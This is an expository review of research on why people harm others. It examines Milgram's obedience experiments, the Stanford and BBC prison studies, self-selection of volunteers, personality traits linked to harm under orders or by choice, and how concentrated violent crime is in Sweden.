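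Grzyb and Dolinski noted that Milgram's "teacher" only tested the learner and never taught him. They expected that a participant who had taught the learner would feel partly responsible for his mistakes. In their 2025 experiment, 40 participants spent about eight minutes teaching the learner pairs of syllables before the test, while another 40 only gave the test. In the shortened procedure, 90% of those who only gave the test reached 150 volts, compared with 77.5% of those who had also taught.

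This difference was not statistically significant. The odds of refusing after teaching could plausibly be anything from a quarter lower to nine times higher. Participants who had taught did need more prodding, with a median of 0.5 prods against 0, so they may have been more reluctant. Grzyb and Dolinski point out that engaged followership makes no clear prediction here. Teaching draws the participant further into the research, which should increase obedience, but also brings him closer to the learner, which should reduce it.

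### What happened to the memory test

If participants hurt another person for the sake of research, as engaged followership proposes, they should have cared whether the research worked. David Kaposi and David Sumeghy's analysis of Milgram's recordings, published in *Political Psychology* in 2026, counts against this explanation. Obedient participants broke the rules of the memory test in nearly half of their rounds, for example by talking over the screams or not announcing the voltage, and they did so more often than people who later quit.

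Several of the people who quit made no mistakes before they refused. Petrova adds that obedient participants' violations stayed frequent after the learner fell silent, when there were no more screams to talk over. The experimenter rarely corrected anyone, and pressing the lever was the only thing every obedient participant did reliably.

Kaposi and Sumeghy conclude that the scientific justification had collapsed, and that the experimenter's silence about it worked as a form of coercive control. The recordings do not show what participants were thinking. A participant may have believed in the research but been too upset to do his part properly, or taken the experimenter's silence as a sign that his mistakes didn't matter. He may also have forgotten a step, or rushed deliberately to make the session easier to bear. The recordings are therefore good evidence against the view that participants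 were committed assistants who worked carefully for science, but weaker evidence against the idea that respect for science brought them into the laboratory and made it harder for them to leave.

### Moving up in small steps

Milgram increased the number of switches on the shock generator from 12 to 30 when he designed it, so each shock was only slightly worse than the one before. It is hard for a participant to say why 165 volts is wrong if 150 was acceptable. A participant who stopped would also have to admit to himself, Milgram wrote, that "everything I have done to this point is bad". According to Smeulers, Edward Erdos argues that the authority only starts this process and that self-deception then keeps it going.

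If giving one shock makes people more willing to give the next, they should be less willing to start with a severe shock than to work up to it, and the chance of quitting should fall as they move up the switches. The chance of quitting did fall in the standard version, where most people who went past 150 volts continued to the end. But it would fall even without this effect, because the most reluctant people leave first. If half of a group would quit at the first protest and the other half would never quit, nobody would leave after that protest.

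Milgram's other versions show that small steps were not enough by themselves. Few people went to the end when they chose their own shock levels or when the experimenter left the room, even though the steps were just as small.

Small steps are not always necessary either. Le and Caspar kept their shocks at the same strength throughout, and participants obeyed about two thirds of the orders to give one. Götz and colleagues' participants went straight from shredding a paper crane to killing beetles. But the shocks were mild, the people who received them had agreed to them, and the beetles were insects rather than people. Most people may still need to work up gradually to something as severe as giving a stranger 450 volts.

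### Refusing to someone's face

Milgram noticed that his participants dreaded seeming "arrogant, untoward, and rude" if they broke off in front of the experimenter. Some researchers think this fear explains more of the obedience than any readiness to follow orders. In support, Grzyb and Dolinski cite a 2024 analysis by R. Künstler, who sorted the versions of Milgram's experiment by whether participants had to clash with the experimenter to stop. An average of 54.6% gave every shock in the versions that required a clash, compared with 11.3% in those that did not.

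This is a very large difference, but the versions also differed in other ways. For example, a participant who chose his own shock levels had no orders to follow, as well as no need to confront anyone. The version in which the experimenter left the room is a better comparison, because the orders stayed the same and a participant could disobey unwatched. The obedience rate in that version was 22.5%.

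Fear of a confrontation can't be the whole explanation. When Milgram put the learner in the same room, obedience fell to 40%, although refusing still meant confronting the same experimenter. Dolinski and Grzyb describe participants as caught between two things they want to avoid, hurting the learner and disappointing the experimenter. Their view accounts for both results, because continuing is more unpleasant when the learner is nearby and stopping is less unpleasant when the experimenter is absent. It would also explain why so many participants were visibly distressed, whether they continued or refused.

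### How refusals happened

In 2008 the psychologist Dominic Packer analysed eight versions of Milgram's experiment and found that participants were most likely to quit at 150 volts, when the learner first demanded to be let out. In the standard version, seven of the 14 people who refused had stopped by 150 volts, and the other seven stopped at various points over the remaining 20 switches.

The learner's pain kept getting worse after 150 volts, so pain alone doesn't explain why so many participants refused at that point. A more likely reason is that the learner demanded to be released, so anyone who continued would be shocking someone who had withdrawn his consent. This timing suggests that participants were listening to the learner, which is hard to reconcile with an agentic state in which only the authority's wishes count. Gradual commitment doesn't predict the timing either, since 150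 volts was just another 15-volt step.

According to Grzyb and Dolinski, the people who quit were most often those who had already hesitated and needed prodding. Matthew Hollander studied transcripts of 117 sessions and found that the conversations often resembled negotiations. Smeulers notes that the experimenter sometimes negotiated dishonestly, leaving the room and pretending to have talked to the learner.

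The fourth prod, "You have no other choice, you must go on", was the only one that was plainly an order, and it was the least effective. In Burger's replication, nobody continued after hearing it. Haslam, Reicher and Birney see this as strong evidence against Milgram, because people who want to follow orders should respond best to the clearest one. But participants heard the fourth prod only after they had resisted the other three. As the psychologist Ervin Staub points out, they already had serious doubts by then, so a gentler fourth prod might have failed too.

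A proper test has to compare the prods without this disadvantage. Haslam, Reicher and Birney tested the prods in an experiment and found that "The experiment requires that you continue" worked best, as engaged followership predicts. Grzyb and Dolinski reply that the experiment took place entirely online, that nobody suffered harm and that no authority put real pressure on the participants.

They also have a different explanation for the failure of the fourth prod, which is that the experimenter tells participants they have no choice after promising that they can leave whenever they like. That certainly applies to the Polish studies, where participants hear or read this promise at least three times. A polite request from a professor may also work as a command without sounding like one. In an article on Medical Xpress (2021), Kaposi describes a participant who asked whether the silent learner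 was all right. The experimenter said "Please continue", and the participant went on to announce 420 volts. Kaposi adds that participants quit as soon as they felt that the experimenter was being rude. If so, the fourth prod may have failed because it made the experimenter seem unreasonable, and its failure is weak evidence about whether people submit to an authority who still seems reasonable.

### What the explanations imply about people

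The agentic state, gradual commitment and fear of confrontation are mainly situational explanations. Any of them could lead someone with no wish to hurt anybody to give a 450-volt shock, and each suggests a change in conditions that should reduce the harm. An organisation could hold people personally responsible for what they do under orders, tell them at the start how far the task will go, or let them withdraw without facing the person in charge.

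People still differ in how strongly these pressures affect them. In Le and Caspar's study, participants refused fewer orders to give shocks if they had more authoritarian attitudes (r = −.42) or gave more weight to respect for authority (r = −.41). Both are dispositions, but neither is a taste for cruelty. The same is true of a reluctance to be rude, which is a pleasant trait in most settings.

Engaged followership is harder to classify as situational or dispositional. A person who harms others for a cause he has believed in for years is acting on a disposition, but an experimenter can get people to identify with a cause during a single session. Reicher, Haslam and Smith compared different versions of the experiment, so their result is about identification produced by the situation. Le and Caspar compared individuals in the same situation and found that identification made no difference to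 who refused. These results can both be correct, and neither reveals much about long-held beliefs.

Outside the laboratory, people often choose which authority to serve. A man who joins a militia because he hates its enemies was committed before he joined, and replacing him with someone who doesn't share that hatred could change how the militia treats its prisoners. Replacing a man who obeys because he is too embarrassed to refuse would probably change much less, since his replacement is likely to be embarrassed too.

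## Prison experiments, assigned roles and self-selection

In Milgram's experiments, an experimenter told participants to continue. If people also become cruel without such orders, just because they hold a position of power, then stopping bad orders would not be enough to prevent cruelty. The Stanford Prison Experiment of August 1971 became famous because it seemed to show that a position of power alone could make people cruel.

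### The Stanford prison

For *Interpersonal Dynamics in a Simulated Prison* (1973), Haney, Banks and Zimbardo advertised for male students to take part in a psychological study of prison life for $15 a day. Of the 75 who replied, they selected the 24 who seemed most stable, most mature and least involved in antisocial behaviour. They randomly assigned half to be guards and half to be prisoners. After one guard dropped out and two reserve prisoners were not needed, 11 guards and 10 prisoners remained.

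The prison was a basement corridor in Stanford's psychology building, with three small cells and an unlit closet for solitary confinement. Real police officers arrested the prisoners at home. Each prisoner wore a numbered smock without underwear, a chain on one ankle and a cap made from a nylon stocking. The guards wore khaki uniforms and mirrored sunglasses, carried wooden batons, and went home after eight-hour shifts. Zimbardo acted as superintendent, and David Jaffe, an undergraduate assistant, acted as warden. They told the guards to keep reasonable order and forbade them to use physical violence.

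The guards lined the prisoners up three times a day to count them. The first counts took about ten minutes, but some later ones lasted several hours because the guards used them to harass the prisoners. In the incidents the researchers filmed, guards made 61 of the 67 insults and 27 of the 32 threats. Zimbardo wrote in the *Boston Globe* in 2004 that guards had also stripped prisoners naked, denied them food and made them clean toilet bowls with their bare hands. Five prisoners left early, four of them after crying, rage or acute anxiety and the fifth with a stress-related rash. Zimbardo ended the experiment after six days, although he had planned for up to two weeks.

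Not all the guards were cruel. Haney and colleagues judged that at least a third, or about four of the 11, had become far more aggressive and dehumanizing than one would expect in a simulation. Others were tough but kept to the rules, and a few hardly used their power at all. But the milder guards didn't stop the cruel ones. One said when something bothered him, he usually walked out and took another duty.

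The researchers nevertheless concluded that the guards' aggression was a "natural" consequence of wearing the uniform and asserting the power that came with it. They called the prison situation a sufficient condition for antisocial behaviour. They also thought they had gone further than Milgram, because their guards had no dominant experimenter standing over them.

The guards behaved differently from one another despite having the same role and uniform, which is a problem for this conclusion. Haney and colleagues replied that personality tests had not predicted who would behave badly. But with only 11 guards, a correlation has to be above about .60 to be statistically significant, and traits rarely correlate that strongly with anything. The researchers had also chosen students who resembled one another, and they admitted that this minimised the effects of individual differences. Their design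 could therefore show very little about whether personality matters.

### How the experimenters directed the guards

In their published article, Haney and colleagues wrote that they had intentionally given the guards only minimal guidelines. Le Texier (2019), who studied the Stanford archive, found that the guards had received precise instructions on how to treat the prisoners, and that the experiment drew heavily on a mock prison Zimbardo's students had run three months earlier. *Manufacturing Pessimism* (Lönnqvist, 2026) cites archival evidence that the organisers coached the guards to create boredom, frustration, fear and powerlessness, and that they suggested details such as blindfolds and strip searches.

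Haney and colleagues acknowledged that the guards generally believed the study was about the prisoners. A guard who believed this could easily think his job was to help the researchers create a realistic prison.

According to In-Mind's *Doing ill for ‘the greater good’*, the most revealing item in the archive may be an 18-minute recording of Jaffe talking to a reluctant guard, John Mark. Jaffe tells Mark that the study needs every guard to be tough and that its results could help reform real prisons. Alexander Haslam, Stephen Reicher and Jay Van Bavel used this recording in 2019 to reinterpret the experiment as a case of leadership. They extend engaged followership to the guards, arguing that the men in charge encouraged cruelty by presenting it as a contribution to a good cause. They conclude in Scientific American's *Rethinking the Infamous Stanford Prison Experiment* that the role of guard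 did not produce cruelty by itself.

Zimbardo rejected these criticisms. In 2018 he argued that Jaffe's encouragement was mild compared with the pressure that wardens and officers put on real guards, who can lose their jobs if they don't take part. He and Haney maintained in a 2020 reply that the experiment still demonstrated the power of dehumanizing environments. This may be true, but it differs from the original claim. If guards become cruel when their superiors want toughness, those superiors are at least partly the cause, and the Stanford experiment no longer goes further than Milgram's.

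Still, the recording shows only that Jaffe tried to make one guard, Mark, tougher, and Mark remained one of the milder guards. Nobody ran a second Stanford prison without coaching, so there is no way to calculate how much of the cruelty the coaching caused.

Some of what Haney and colleagues reported is also hard to explain by coaching alone. Guards often harassed prisoners more when they were alone with them and out of range of the recording equipment. One guard kept a prisoner in solitary confinement longer than the rules allowed and tried to hide this from the experimenters, whom he thought too soft. A guard who was cruel only to please the experimenters would have had no reason to hide it from them.

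Another objection is that participants were acting. The Stanford Daily's *Unchaining the Stanford Prison Experiment* describes how the journalist Ben Blum drew attention in 2018 to participants who said so. Most of the guards had already said something similar in 1971, when the researchers asked why they had kept harassing prisoners who were breaking down. But none of them had doubted that the prisoners' distress was real. Milgram's participants could excuse themselves by saying they thought the shocks were fake, whereas a guard who knowingly humiliates a distressed prisoner is cruel even if he thinks he is performing. If the guards were acting, however, their behaviour reveals more about what they thought the study required than about what power does to people.

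### The BBC prison

Reicher and Haslam ran another mock prison in a television studio in December 2001, which the BBC filmed for a documentary series. They published their analysis in 2006. Five of the 15 men were guards and ten were prisoners. The researchers asked the guards to keep the prison running smoothly but didn't take charge of it or tell the guards how to treat anyone.

These guards never united. Several were uncomfortable with their power, and the guards disagreed about how to use it. At first the prisoners believed that good behavior could earn them promotion to guard, and one prisoner was promoted. The researchers then announced that there would be no more promotions, and the remaining prisoners began working together against the guards. On the sixth day some of them broke out of their cell, and the guards' authority collapsed.

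The participants then set up a commune in which everyone was equal. It soon ran into trouble because some of them wouldn't follow its rules, and a small group began planning a much harsher regime with themselves as guards. The researchers ended the study on the eighth day. Lönnqvist emphasises the egalitarian commune as a contrast with Stanford, but the plan for a harsher regime is equally part of the result. Reicher and Haslam concluded that tyranny becomes attractive when groups fail, and that having power over others does not automatically lead to it.

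A single prison whose guards were not cruel would refute the claim that a guard's role is sufficient for cruelty. The BBC prison comes close to being such a case. It can't show that roles have no effect, or that its guards behaved differently because they weren't coached, since it differed from Stanford in many other ways. It took place in another country 30 years later, with different men and promotions that the researchers introduced and then withdrew.

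The cameras were another difference, because men who expect millions of people to watch them have a strong reason not to look like bullies. Zimbardo dismissed the study as reality television. Reicher and Haslam replied that the participants could hardly have kept up a performance for so many days, and that their questionnaire answers and stress hormone levels changed along with their behaviour. This makes it unlikely that everything was an act, but the cameras could still have restrained the guards. The study also had only one group of 15 people, and the prison might have developed quite differently if two of the five guards had enjoyed giving orders.

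### Why random assignment doesn't remove self-selection

Haney and colleagues assigned the roles at random, so guards and prisoners differed only by chance at the start. But both groups came from people who had answered an advertisement, and those people may have differed from everyone else.

Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 male students would bully prisoners given the chance. If 12% of these 100 answer an advertisement for a prison study, but only 3% of the other 900 do, then 12 bullies and 27 others apply. Bullies make up 31% of the applicants, compared with 10% of the students. If the experimenters take 24 applicants and randomly make half of them guards and half prisoners, each group will contain three or four bullies on average. Only the bullies who become guards will act like bullies, because the prisoners have no power over anyone.

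The comparison between guards and prisoners would be fair, and it would correctly show that the role affected these men. But anyone who concluded that a third of ordinary students become bullies when given power would be wrong by a factor of three. These numbers are invented, and interviews might remove some of the bullies, but the example shows that self-selection alone could produce a result like Stanford's.

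Ervin Staub suggested in 1989 that self-selection had contributed to the hostility at Stanford. Carnahan and McFarland (2007), in *Revisiting the Stanford prison experiment*, were the first to investigate whether an advertisement like Zimbardo's attracts unusual people. They placed notices in student newspapers in Kentucky and Tennessee offering male students $70 a day, the equivalent of $15 in 1971. Some notices offered "a psychological study of prison life" and others just "a psychological study". Applicants all filled in personality questionnaires, but no prison study took place.

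In a draft of the article, *Let's Go Directly to Jail!*, Carnahan and McFarland report that they first excluded 48 applicants because they or their family members had mental health problems or had engaged in crime or repeated antisocial behaviour. This left 61 applicants for the general study after two weeks, but only 30 for the prison study after about six weeks, even though they ran its notice again at two more universities. The words "of prison life" apparently put many students off.

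The table shows the average answers of those who remained, on a scale from 1 to 5. The last column is a rough conversion of the draft's test statistics into correlations.

| Trait | Prison study (30) | General study (61) | Approximate r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressiveness | 3.2 | 2.5 | .38 |
| Social dominance (approval of some groups dominating others) | 2.6 | 2.0 | .33 |
| Narcissism | 3.7 | 3.3 | .31 |
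| Machiavellianism | 3.0 | 2.7 | .26 |
| Authoritarianism | 2.7 | 2.4 | .18 |
| Empathy | 3.4 | 3.6 | −.20 |
| Altruism | 2.4 | 2.6 | −.20 |

All seven differences were in the direction Carnahan and McFarland predicted. The last three are weaker evidence because they were significant only in one-tailed tests, which look for a difference in the predicted direction alone. The prison volunteers' average scores were close to the middle of the scale on most of the traits, so they were not an extreme group.

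Applicants might have given the answers they thought researchers running a prison study wanted. To test this, Carnahan and McFarland asked other students to fill in the questionnaires as if they were applying for one study or the other, and the two groups did not differ on any trait. This result makes the explanation less likely, although students who only imagine applying have less reason to adjust their answers than people who want the money.

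When 42 male students described the public image of prisoners and of guards, they rated both as more aggressive, manipulative and dominating than the average man. Aggressive men who find that environment attractive might therefore have been willing to volunteer even though they were as likely to become prisoners as guards.

### Whether it happened at Stanford

The advertisement study doesn't show that its volunteers would have abused anyone, since they never became guards. According to The Psychologist, Carnahan and McFarland think that people with similar tendencies may weaken each other's restraint, so that even small differences in personality could greatly affect a group. They have no data on this. They wrote that the implications for Stanford were conjecture, but that their results favoured an interaction between person and situation over a purely situational account.

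In a 2009 reply, Haney and Zimbardo argued that they had dealt with personality carefully in 1971. They accused psychology of a "persistent dispositionalism" that attributes abuse to people's traits no matter how much evidence there is for the power of circumstances.

The best evidence that the Stanford students were ordinary is a personality test they took the day before the experiment. It measured eight traits, including empathy and trustworthiness, and on each one the averages for guards and prisoners were both between the 40th and 60th percentiles for men. In Carnahan and McFarland's study, the average prison volunteer scored at about the 33rd percentile of the other volunteers on empathy. An equally large bias at Stanford would probably have been visible, although the two studies used different tests and averages from small groups vary a lot by chance. But the Stanford test had no scale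 for narcissism or social dominance, so the volunteers could have been unusual in ways it did not measure.

Carnahan and McFarland pointed to the Stanford students' scores on the F-scale, an old measure of authoritarianism. The students averaged about 4.6, compared with 3.8 for the 2,099 people who took it when Adorno and his colleagues developed it, and 4.7 for a group of inmates at San Quentin prison. But the Stanford figures can't be compared with the older ones, because Haney and colleagues also reported an average of 7.78 for the student prisoners who stayed to the end of the experiment, and the highest possible score on the original scale was 7. They must have scored it differently or made a mistake.

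Nobody knows whether self-selection affected the Stanford result. In *A situation's first powers are attracting volunteers and selecting participants*, McFarland and Carnahan (2009) replied to Haney and Zimbardo with the more general argument that people choose situations and are chosen for them by others, and that both kinds of choice depend partly on personality.

Researchers have suggested that self-selection also occurred at Abu Ghraib, the prison in Iraq where American soldiers abused detainees in 2003. Zimbardo had compared the guards there to those in his Stanford prison experiment. But the commander of their company, Donald Reese, testified that two of the leading abusers, Charles Graner and Ivan Frederick, had asked to work in the high-security block because they had been prison guards at home. Reese had no experience of prisons and agreed. The two men were therefore not there by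 chance, and a commander who knew more about prisons might have chosen others. The testimony doesn't show how they would have behaved in a better-run prison, so it supports an interaction between person and situation more than a purely dispositional explanation.

### Why the pessimistic reading lasted

The simple version of the Stanford experiment remained in textbooks despite these problems. Lönnqvist argues that social psychology rewards pessimistic findings about human nature and proposes two mechanisms.

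The first is that journals and the media favour whatever is new, dramatic and morally shocking. He cites evidence from other researchers, including findings that editors at 49 journals were more likely to accept novel papers and that adding negative words to news headlines got more people to click in randomised tests. He also counted pages in three introductory textbooks. Chapters on conformity, prejudice, aggression and similar topics took up 77% to 80% of the pages he classified, and chapters on helping and cooperation took up the rest. This count is crude because it treats every page on conformity as pessimistic, including any that describe people who resisted.

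The second mechanism is that pessimistic findings are useful to institutions. If ordinary people are biased, obedient and easily corrupted, organisations need experts to train and supervise them, which gives psychologists work and authority. Lönnqvist calls this part of his argument "interpretive rather than directly demonstrated". His main example is unconscious bias training, which many organisations adopted although the test behind it predicts discrimination only weakly. He has no comparable evidence that the Stanford experiment survived because it was useful to anyone.

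Even his better-supported mechanism can't establish what caused the guards' behaviour, since a finding that spread because it was shocking may still be correct. The same incentives also reward dramatic debunking. Le Texier called his book on the experiment *Histoire d'un mensonge* ("Story of a Lie"), a title that attracts more readers than the cautious conclusion that a small, badly controlled study proved less than its organisers claimed.

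## Personality traits that predict harming others

The guards in the Stanford prison experiment behaved very differently from one another, but there were too few of them to show whether personality was the reason. Larger studies have since compared people's traits with how much they hurt someone, and the traits that predict harm seem to depend on whether anyone ordered it. People who respect authority, and perhaps people who are cooperative and dutiful, are more likely to hurt others when ordered to, while people who are callous or enjoy cruelty are more likely to do it by choice.

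If this contrast holds, a man who gives a stranger severe shocks because he was told to may be unusually considerate in the rest of his life, and a test for callousness would not identify him.

### Harm under orders

Stanley Milgram and his colleague Alan Elms reported in 1966 that fully obedient participants from the first four versions of Milgram's experiment scored higher than others on the F-scale, an old measure of authoritarianism.

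Psychologists now usually describe personality with five broad traits, the Big Five. Bègue and colleagues expected two of them, agreeableness and conscientiousness, to predict obedience. Agreeable people avoid upsetting others and easily go along with what others expect. Conscientious people are self-disciplined and have a strong sense of duty. Both traits are usually welcome, and people who have them tend to be less aggressive and better parents. Some observers, including Hannah Arendt, had seen both traits in Adolf Eichmann.

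Eight months after the French game-show version of Milgram's experiment, the researchers telephoned participants for what they called an opinion poll, without mentioning the show. They left out participants from the version in which the host walked off the stage, because it had no authority figure to obey. The 35 men and 31 women who took part rated themselves on 40 adjectives and answered questions about politics. The table shows how their answers correlated with the highest shock they had given.

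| Characteristic | r | Plausible range (95%) |
|---|---|---|
| Conscientiousness | .34 | .11 to .54 |
| Agreeableness | .26 | .03 to .47 |
| Neuroticism (a tendency to feel anxious, angry or sad) | .08 | −.15 to .30 |
| Extraversion | .03 | −.22 to .29 |
| Openness (imagination and broad-mindedness) | −.03 | −.26 to .21 |
| Placing oneself further to the political right | .32 | .11 to .51 |

The first two correlations are fairly large for personality research, and Bègue and colleagues had predicted both. But the sample was small, and the true correlation for agreeableness could be close to zero. Only about 16 people in these versions of the show had refused to continue, so the result depends heavily on how those few people described themselves.

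The researchers also measured the traits only after the experiment. They acknowledge that taking part could have changed participants' traits, though they think this unlikely because the Big Five are fairly stable in adults. A participant who felt bad about what he had done might also have wanted to describe himself as kind and dependable. The long delay and the disguised purpose of the call make this less likely but don't rule it out.

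The researchers also asked participants about signing petitions, demonstrating, striking and occupying buildings. Women who had done these things, or said they might, tended to give lower shocks (a correlation with a magnitude of .38), but men showed no such relationship. The sample included 31 women, so the result for women could easily be due to chance.

*A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (Caspar, 2021) avoided several of these problems. Caspar gave 179 volunteers personality questionnaires before they took turns giving each other mild real shocks, as in Le and Caspar's later study. The person giving the shocks sat alone, heard orders through headphones and watched the other person's hand twitch on a screen. The orders were to give a shock in 64 rounds and not to give one in another 32. Most volunteers also did rounds in which they could choose freely. They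 gave a shock about 32% of the time when free to choose and 68% of the time when ordered to.

Volunteers refused more of the orders to give a shock if they attached less moral importance to respect for authority (r = −.26) or to purity, meaning decency and sanctity (r = −.30). No other scale gave a clear result, including a measure of empathy and a short questionnaire on psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. A callous person might be willing to give shocks, but many people who are not callous also give them when ordered to, so callousness explains less of the difference between those who obey and those who refuse.

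Caspar also varied the conditions, so traits and situations in her experiment can be compared on the same scale. She gave half of the volunteers a scientific reason for the orders, and their refusal rate was 20%, compared with 43% for the others. The rate was also lower when volunteers were paid five cents for each shock, at 25% compared with 45% without payment. These differences convert to correlations of roughly .29 and .27, about the same size as those for the two moral attitudes.

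The behavior of a volunteer's partner predicted refusals better than any of these measures. When the two people in a pair swapped roles, the second tended to refuse more often if the first had done so (r = .51). Part of this correlation must arise because both were in the same version of the experiment, with the same reason and the same pay. Some people may also have treated their partner the way their partner had just treated them.

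The 70 volunteers who never deliberately disobeyed explained why in their own words. Of these, 31 mentioned helping science, 31 mentioned respect for authority, and 17 said the shocks were tolerable (some gave more than one reason). These explanations fit the trait results, although anyone who enjoyed giving the shocks would probably not have written that down.

Other studies found no link between personality and obedience. In 2012 Piero Bocchiaro, Philip Zimbardo and Paul van Lange gave people an unethical request that they could obey, refuse or report. According to Bègue and colleagues, people who obeyed and people who disobeyed did not differ on any of the standard personality measures. Bègue and colleagues also warn that some of the older studies that found links, for example with hostility or trust, did not meet minimal standards.

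Attitudes to authority are the best-supported predictor of harm under orders. The link appears in Elms and Milgram's work, in Caspar's experiment and in Le and Caspar's later one, though a few studies failed to find it. It is plausible that agreeable and conscientious people obey more, but the evidence comes mainly from one small study.

### Harm by choice

Research on freely chosen harm has focused on four "dark" traits. Sadism is a tendency to enjoy causing or watching suffering. Psychopathy combines callousness and a lack of guilt with impulsive, antisocial behaviour. Machiavellianism is a readiness to use other people strategically. Narcissism is an inflated sense of importance and entitlement.

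In *Commanding or Being a Simple Intermediary*, Caspar, Ioumpa and colleagues (2022) had participants tell an agent, either a person or a simple robot, whether to shock a volunteer whose hand they could see on a screen. In the free rounds, participants heard only "you can decide". Each shock earned them five cents, so ordering a shock in all 60 rounds with one agent earned three euros.

Participants ordered an average of about 23 shocks out of 60. Some ordered none and others ordered all 60, although everyone had the same freedom and the same pay. Across two experiments with fewer than 90 people in total, those who scored higher on primary psychopathy, the callous and manipulative side of the trait, ordered more shocks (r = .37). If the relationship is linear, someone who scored two standard deviations above the mean (higher than about 98% of people) would order about 36.

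This result is tentative. In a sample of this size, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about .17 to .54. Caspar and colleagues found it by testing many questionnaire scales without a prediction, though they corrected for the number of tests. The same participants also filled in the short questionnaire on psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, which gave no clear result. If callousness mattered a great deal, a second measure of psychopathy would probably show some sign of it.

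People who cared more about authority (.30) and purity (.34) also ordered more shocks. The same attitudes were associated with obedience in Caspar's earlier experiment, so they don't distinguish people who harm others under orders from those who do so by choice. This may be because nobody in a laboratory is completely free of authority. The experimenter had set up, allowed and paid for the shocks, and a deferential participant could easily have taken the payment as a hint about what she wanted.

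The second experiment also recorded brain activity, which does not depend on how people describe themselves. Participants whose brains responded more strongly when they saw the hand receive a shock ordered fewer shocks, with correlations of −.43 and −.56 for two parts of the response. Only about 30 people had usable recordings, so these correlations are also uncertain, but they are consistent with the idea that people choose to do more harm when others' pain affects them less.

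The participants who ordered shocks for money showed instrumental cruelty at most, since the payment gave them a reason other than enjoyment. Buckels, Jones and Paulhus (2013) looked for cruelty that people enjoy in *Behavioral Confirmation of Everyday Sadism*. In one experiment, people chose between several unpleasant tasks, including killing live insects in a grinder (they didn't know that the grinder left the insects unharmed). Those who scored higher on sadism were more likely to choose to kill the insects.

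In their other experiment, people could blast an innocent opponent with loud noise. When this took no effort, people with any of several dark traits did more of it. When they had to earn the chance by doing a boring task first, only those who scored high on sadism were willing to. This is a good test because someone merely indifferent to the victim has no reason to put in the effort. Killing insects and blasting noise are much milder than torture, and the experiments do not show what the same people would do with more power over a victim.

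Callousness may affect how people feel about obeying more than whether they obey. Cheng, Chou and colleagues (2021), in *Psychopathic traits mediate guilt-related anterior midcingulate activity under authority pressure*, ordered 56 people in Taiwan to press a button that started a short animation, which sometimes showed one person hurting another. People with higher and lower psychopathy scores took about the same time to press it for the harmful scenes (1.21 and 1.25 seconds). Psychopathic traits did affect how closely people's actions were related to the guilt they reported. But nobody could refuse and nobody got hurt, so the experiment can't show who would disobey a real order.

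These studies support the contrast between ordered and freely chosen harm but don't establish it. They mostly used different questionnaires for the two kinds of harm, and the one dark-trait questionnaire that Caspar used in both of her experiments gave no clear result in either. The evidence is better for cruelty that people enjoy than for harm they do for a small reward, which may come from callousness, deference or both.

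### How many people score high

Dark traits tend to occur together, which led Morten Moshagen, Benjamin Hilbig and Ingo Zettler to propose in 2018 that they have a common core. They called it the Dark Factor of Personality, or D. People high in D pursue their own interests ruthlessly, accept or even want the harm this does to others, and hold beliefs that justify it. A sadist and a con man could both be high in D but gain different things from other people's misfortune.

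Dark traits overlap partly because psychologists count a trait as dark only if it goes with harmful or immoral behaviour, as *On the (number of) aversive traits it takes* explains. Each trait can also include features that are not harmful in themselves. Psychopathy, for example, combines meanness with disinhibition, or poor impulse control, and a person can be impulsive without wishing anyone ill.

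These traits are matters of degree, like height. There is no natural line between psychopaths and everyone else, so the number of "psychopaths" depends on where researchers draw one. The table shows how much the cutoff matters, using estimates from the essay *What is malevolence?*. Narcissistic personality disorder is the clinical diagnosis for severe narcissism.

| Characteristic | Cut-off | Share above it |
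|---|---|---|
| Psychopathy | The various cut-offs of all the tests in a meta-analysis of 11,497 adults | 4.5% |
| Psychopathy | The cut-off of a clinical checklist that gives weight to criminal behaviour | 1.2% |
| Narcissistic personality disorder | Five of nine symptoms, at least one of which causes problems in social life or work | 6.2% |
| Narcissistic personality disorder | Five of nine symptoms, all of which cause distress or problems | 1.0% |
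| D | A score of 4 or more out of 5 on a public website | About 3% |

The two figures for narcissistic personality disorder come from the same survey of 43,093 American adults, and the stricter rule removes more than four fifths of the cases. The psychopathy figures come from small samples, so the 4.5% could plausibly be anything from 1.6% to 7.9%. The figure for D comes from people who chose to take a personality test on a website and may not be typical of the public. A few per cent of people probably score high on any one of these traits under common definitions, but an exact figure would not mean much.

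Milder signs of such traits are much more common. In a survey of more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries, nearly 17% agreed that they would like to make some people suffer even if it meant going to hell with them. About 12% disagreed that hurting people would make them very uncomfortable. Some respondents were probably joking, and others may have been thinking of a particular person who had wronged them, such as an abusive father, rather than expressing a general taste for cruelty. Self-reports can also understate such feelings, because people have reasons to hide them, especially when a job depends on their answers.

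### How concentrated violence is in peacetime

In peacetime, most people are not ordered to hurt anyone, so violent crime is a rough guide to the harm people do by choice. In *The 1% of the population accountable for 63% of all violent crime*, Falk, Wallinius and colleagues (2013) used national registers to count every violent crime conviction from 1973 to 2004 among almost 2.4 million people born in Sweden between 1958 and 1980.

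Only 3.9% of these people had any such conviction. The 24,342 who had three or more made up 1.0% of the population and accounted for 63.2% of the convictions. The 0.1% of the population with at least 11 convictions accounted for about 20%.

Convictions were far more concentrated than chance can explain. There were 234,383 convictions, or about one for every ten people, so most people would have had none even if everyone had been equally likely to get one. But if convictions had fallen at random, only about 350 people would have had three or more, and the 1% of people with the most convictions would have accounted for about 15% of the total.

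The concentration of violence in Sweden is also far greater than the experiments on psychopathy would predict. If the correlation of .37 from the free-choice experiments applied to everyone, the 2% of people with the highest psychopathy scores would order only about 3% of the shocks. A single trait that correlates moderately with harm cannot produce a concentration close to Sweden's. The most violent offenders probably differ from other people in several ways, and their circumstances differ too.

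The hospital records of the Swedish offenders are consistent with this. The table shows how many had been inpatients diagnosed with a personality disorder (a broader category than psychopathy) or a drug or alcohol disorder.

| Violent convictions | Personality disorder | Drug or alcohol disorder |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.4% | 1.6% |
| 1 or 2 | 3.2% | 12.7% |
| 3 to 10 | 8.8% | 31.5% |
| 11 or more | 22.2% | 59.7% |

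Personality disorders were more than 50 times as common in the most violent group as among people with no violent convictions. More than three quarters of that group had no such diagnosis, though, and drug and alcohol problems were much more common. The registers would have missed anyone never hospitalized for their disorder, so the true rates of both problems were probably higher in every group.

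Convictions are also a poor measure of cruelty. Falk and colleagues counted convictions for homicide, assault, robbery, threats, arson and violence against a police officer. This measure includes a drunk convicted of shoving a police officer but misses a man who torments his wife for years without being reported. They excluded sexual offences, which may have partly different causes, and first-generation immigrants, whose data were incomplete.

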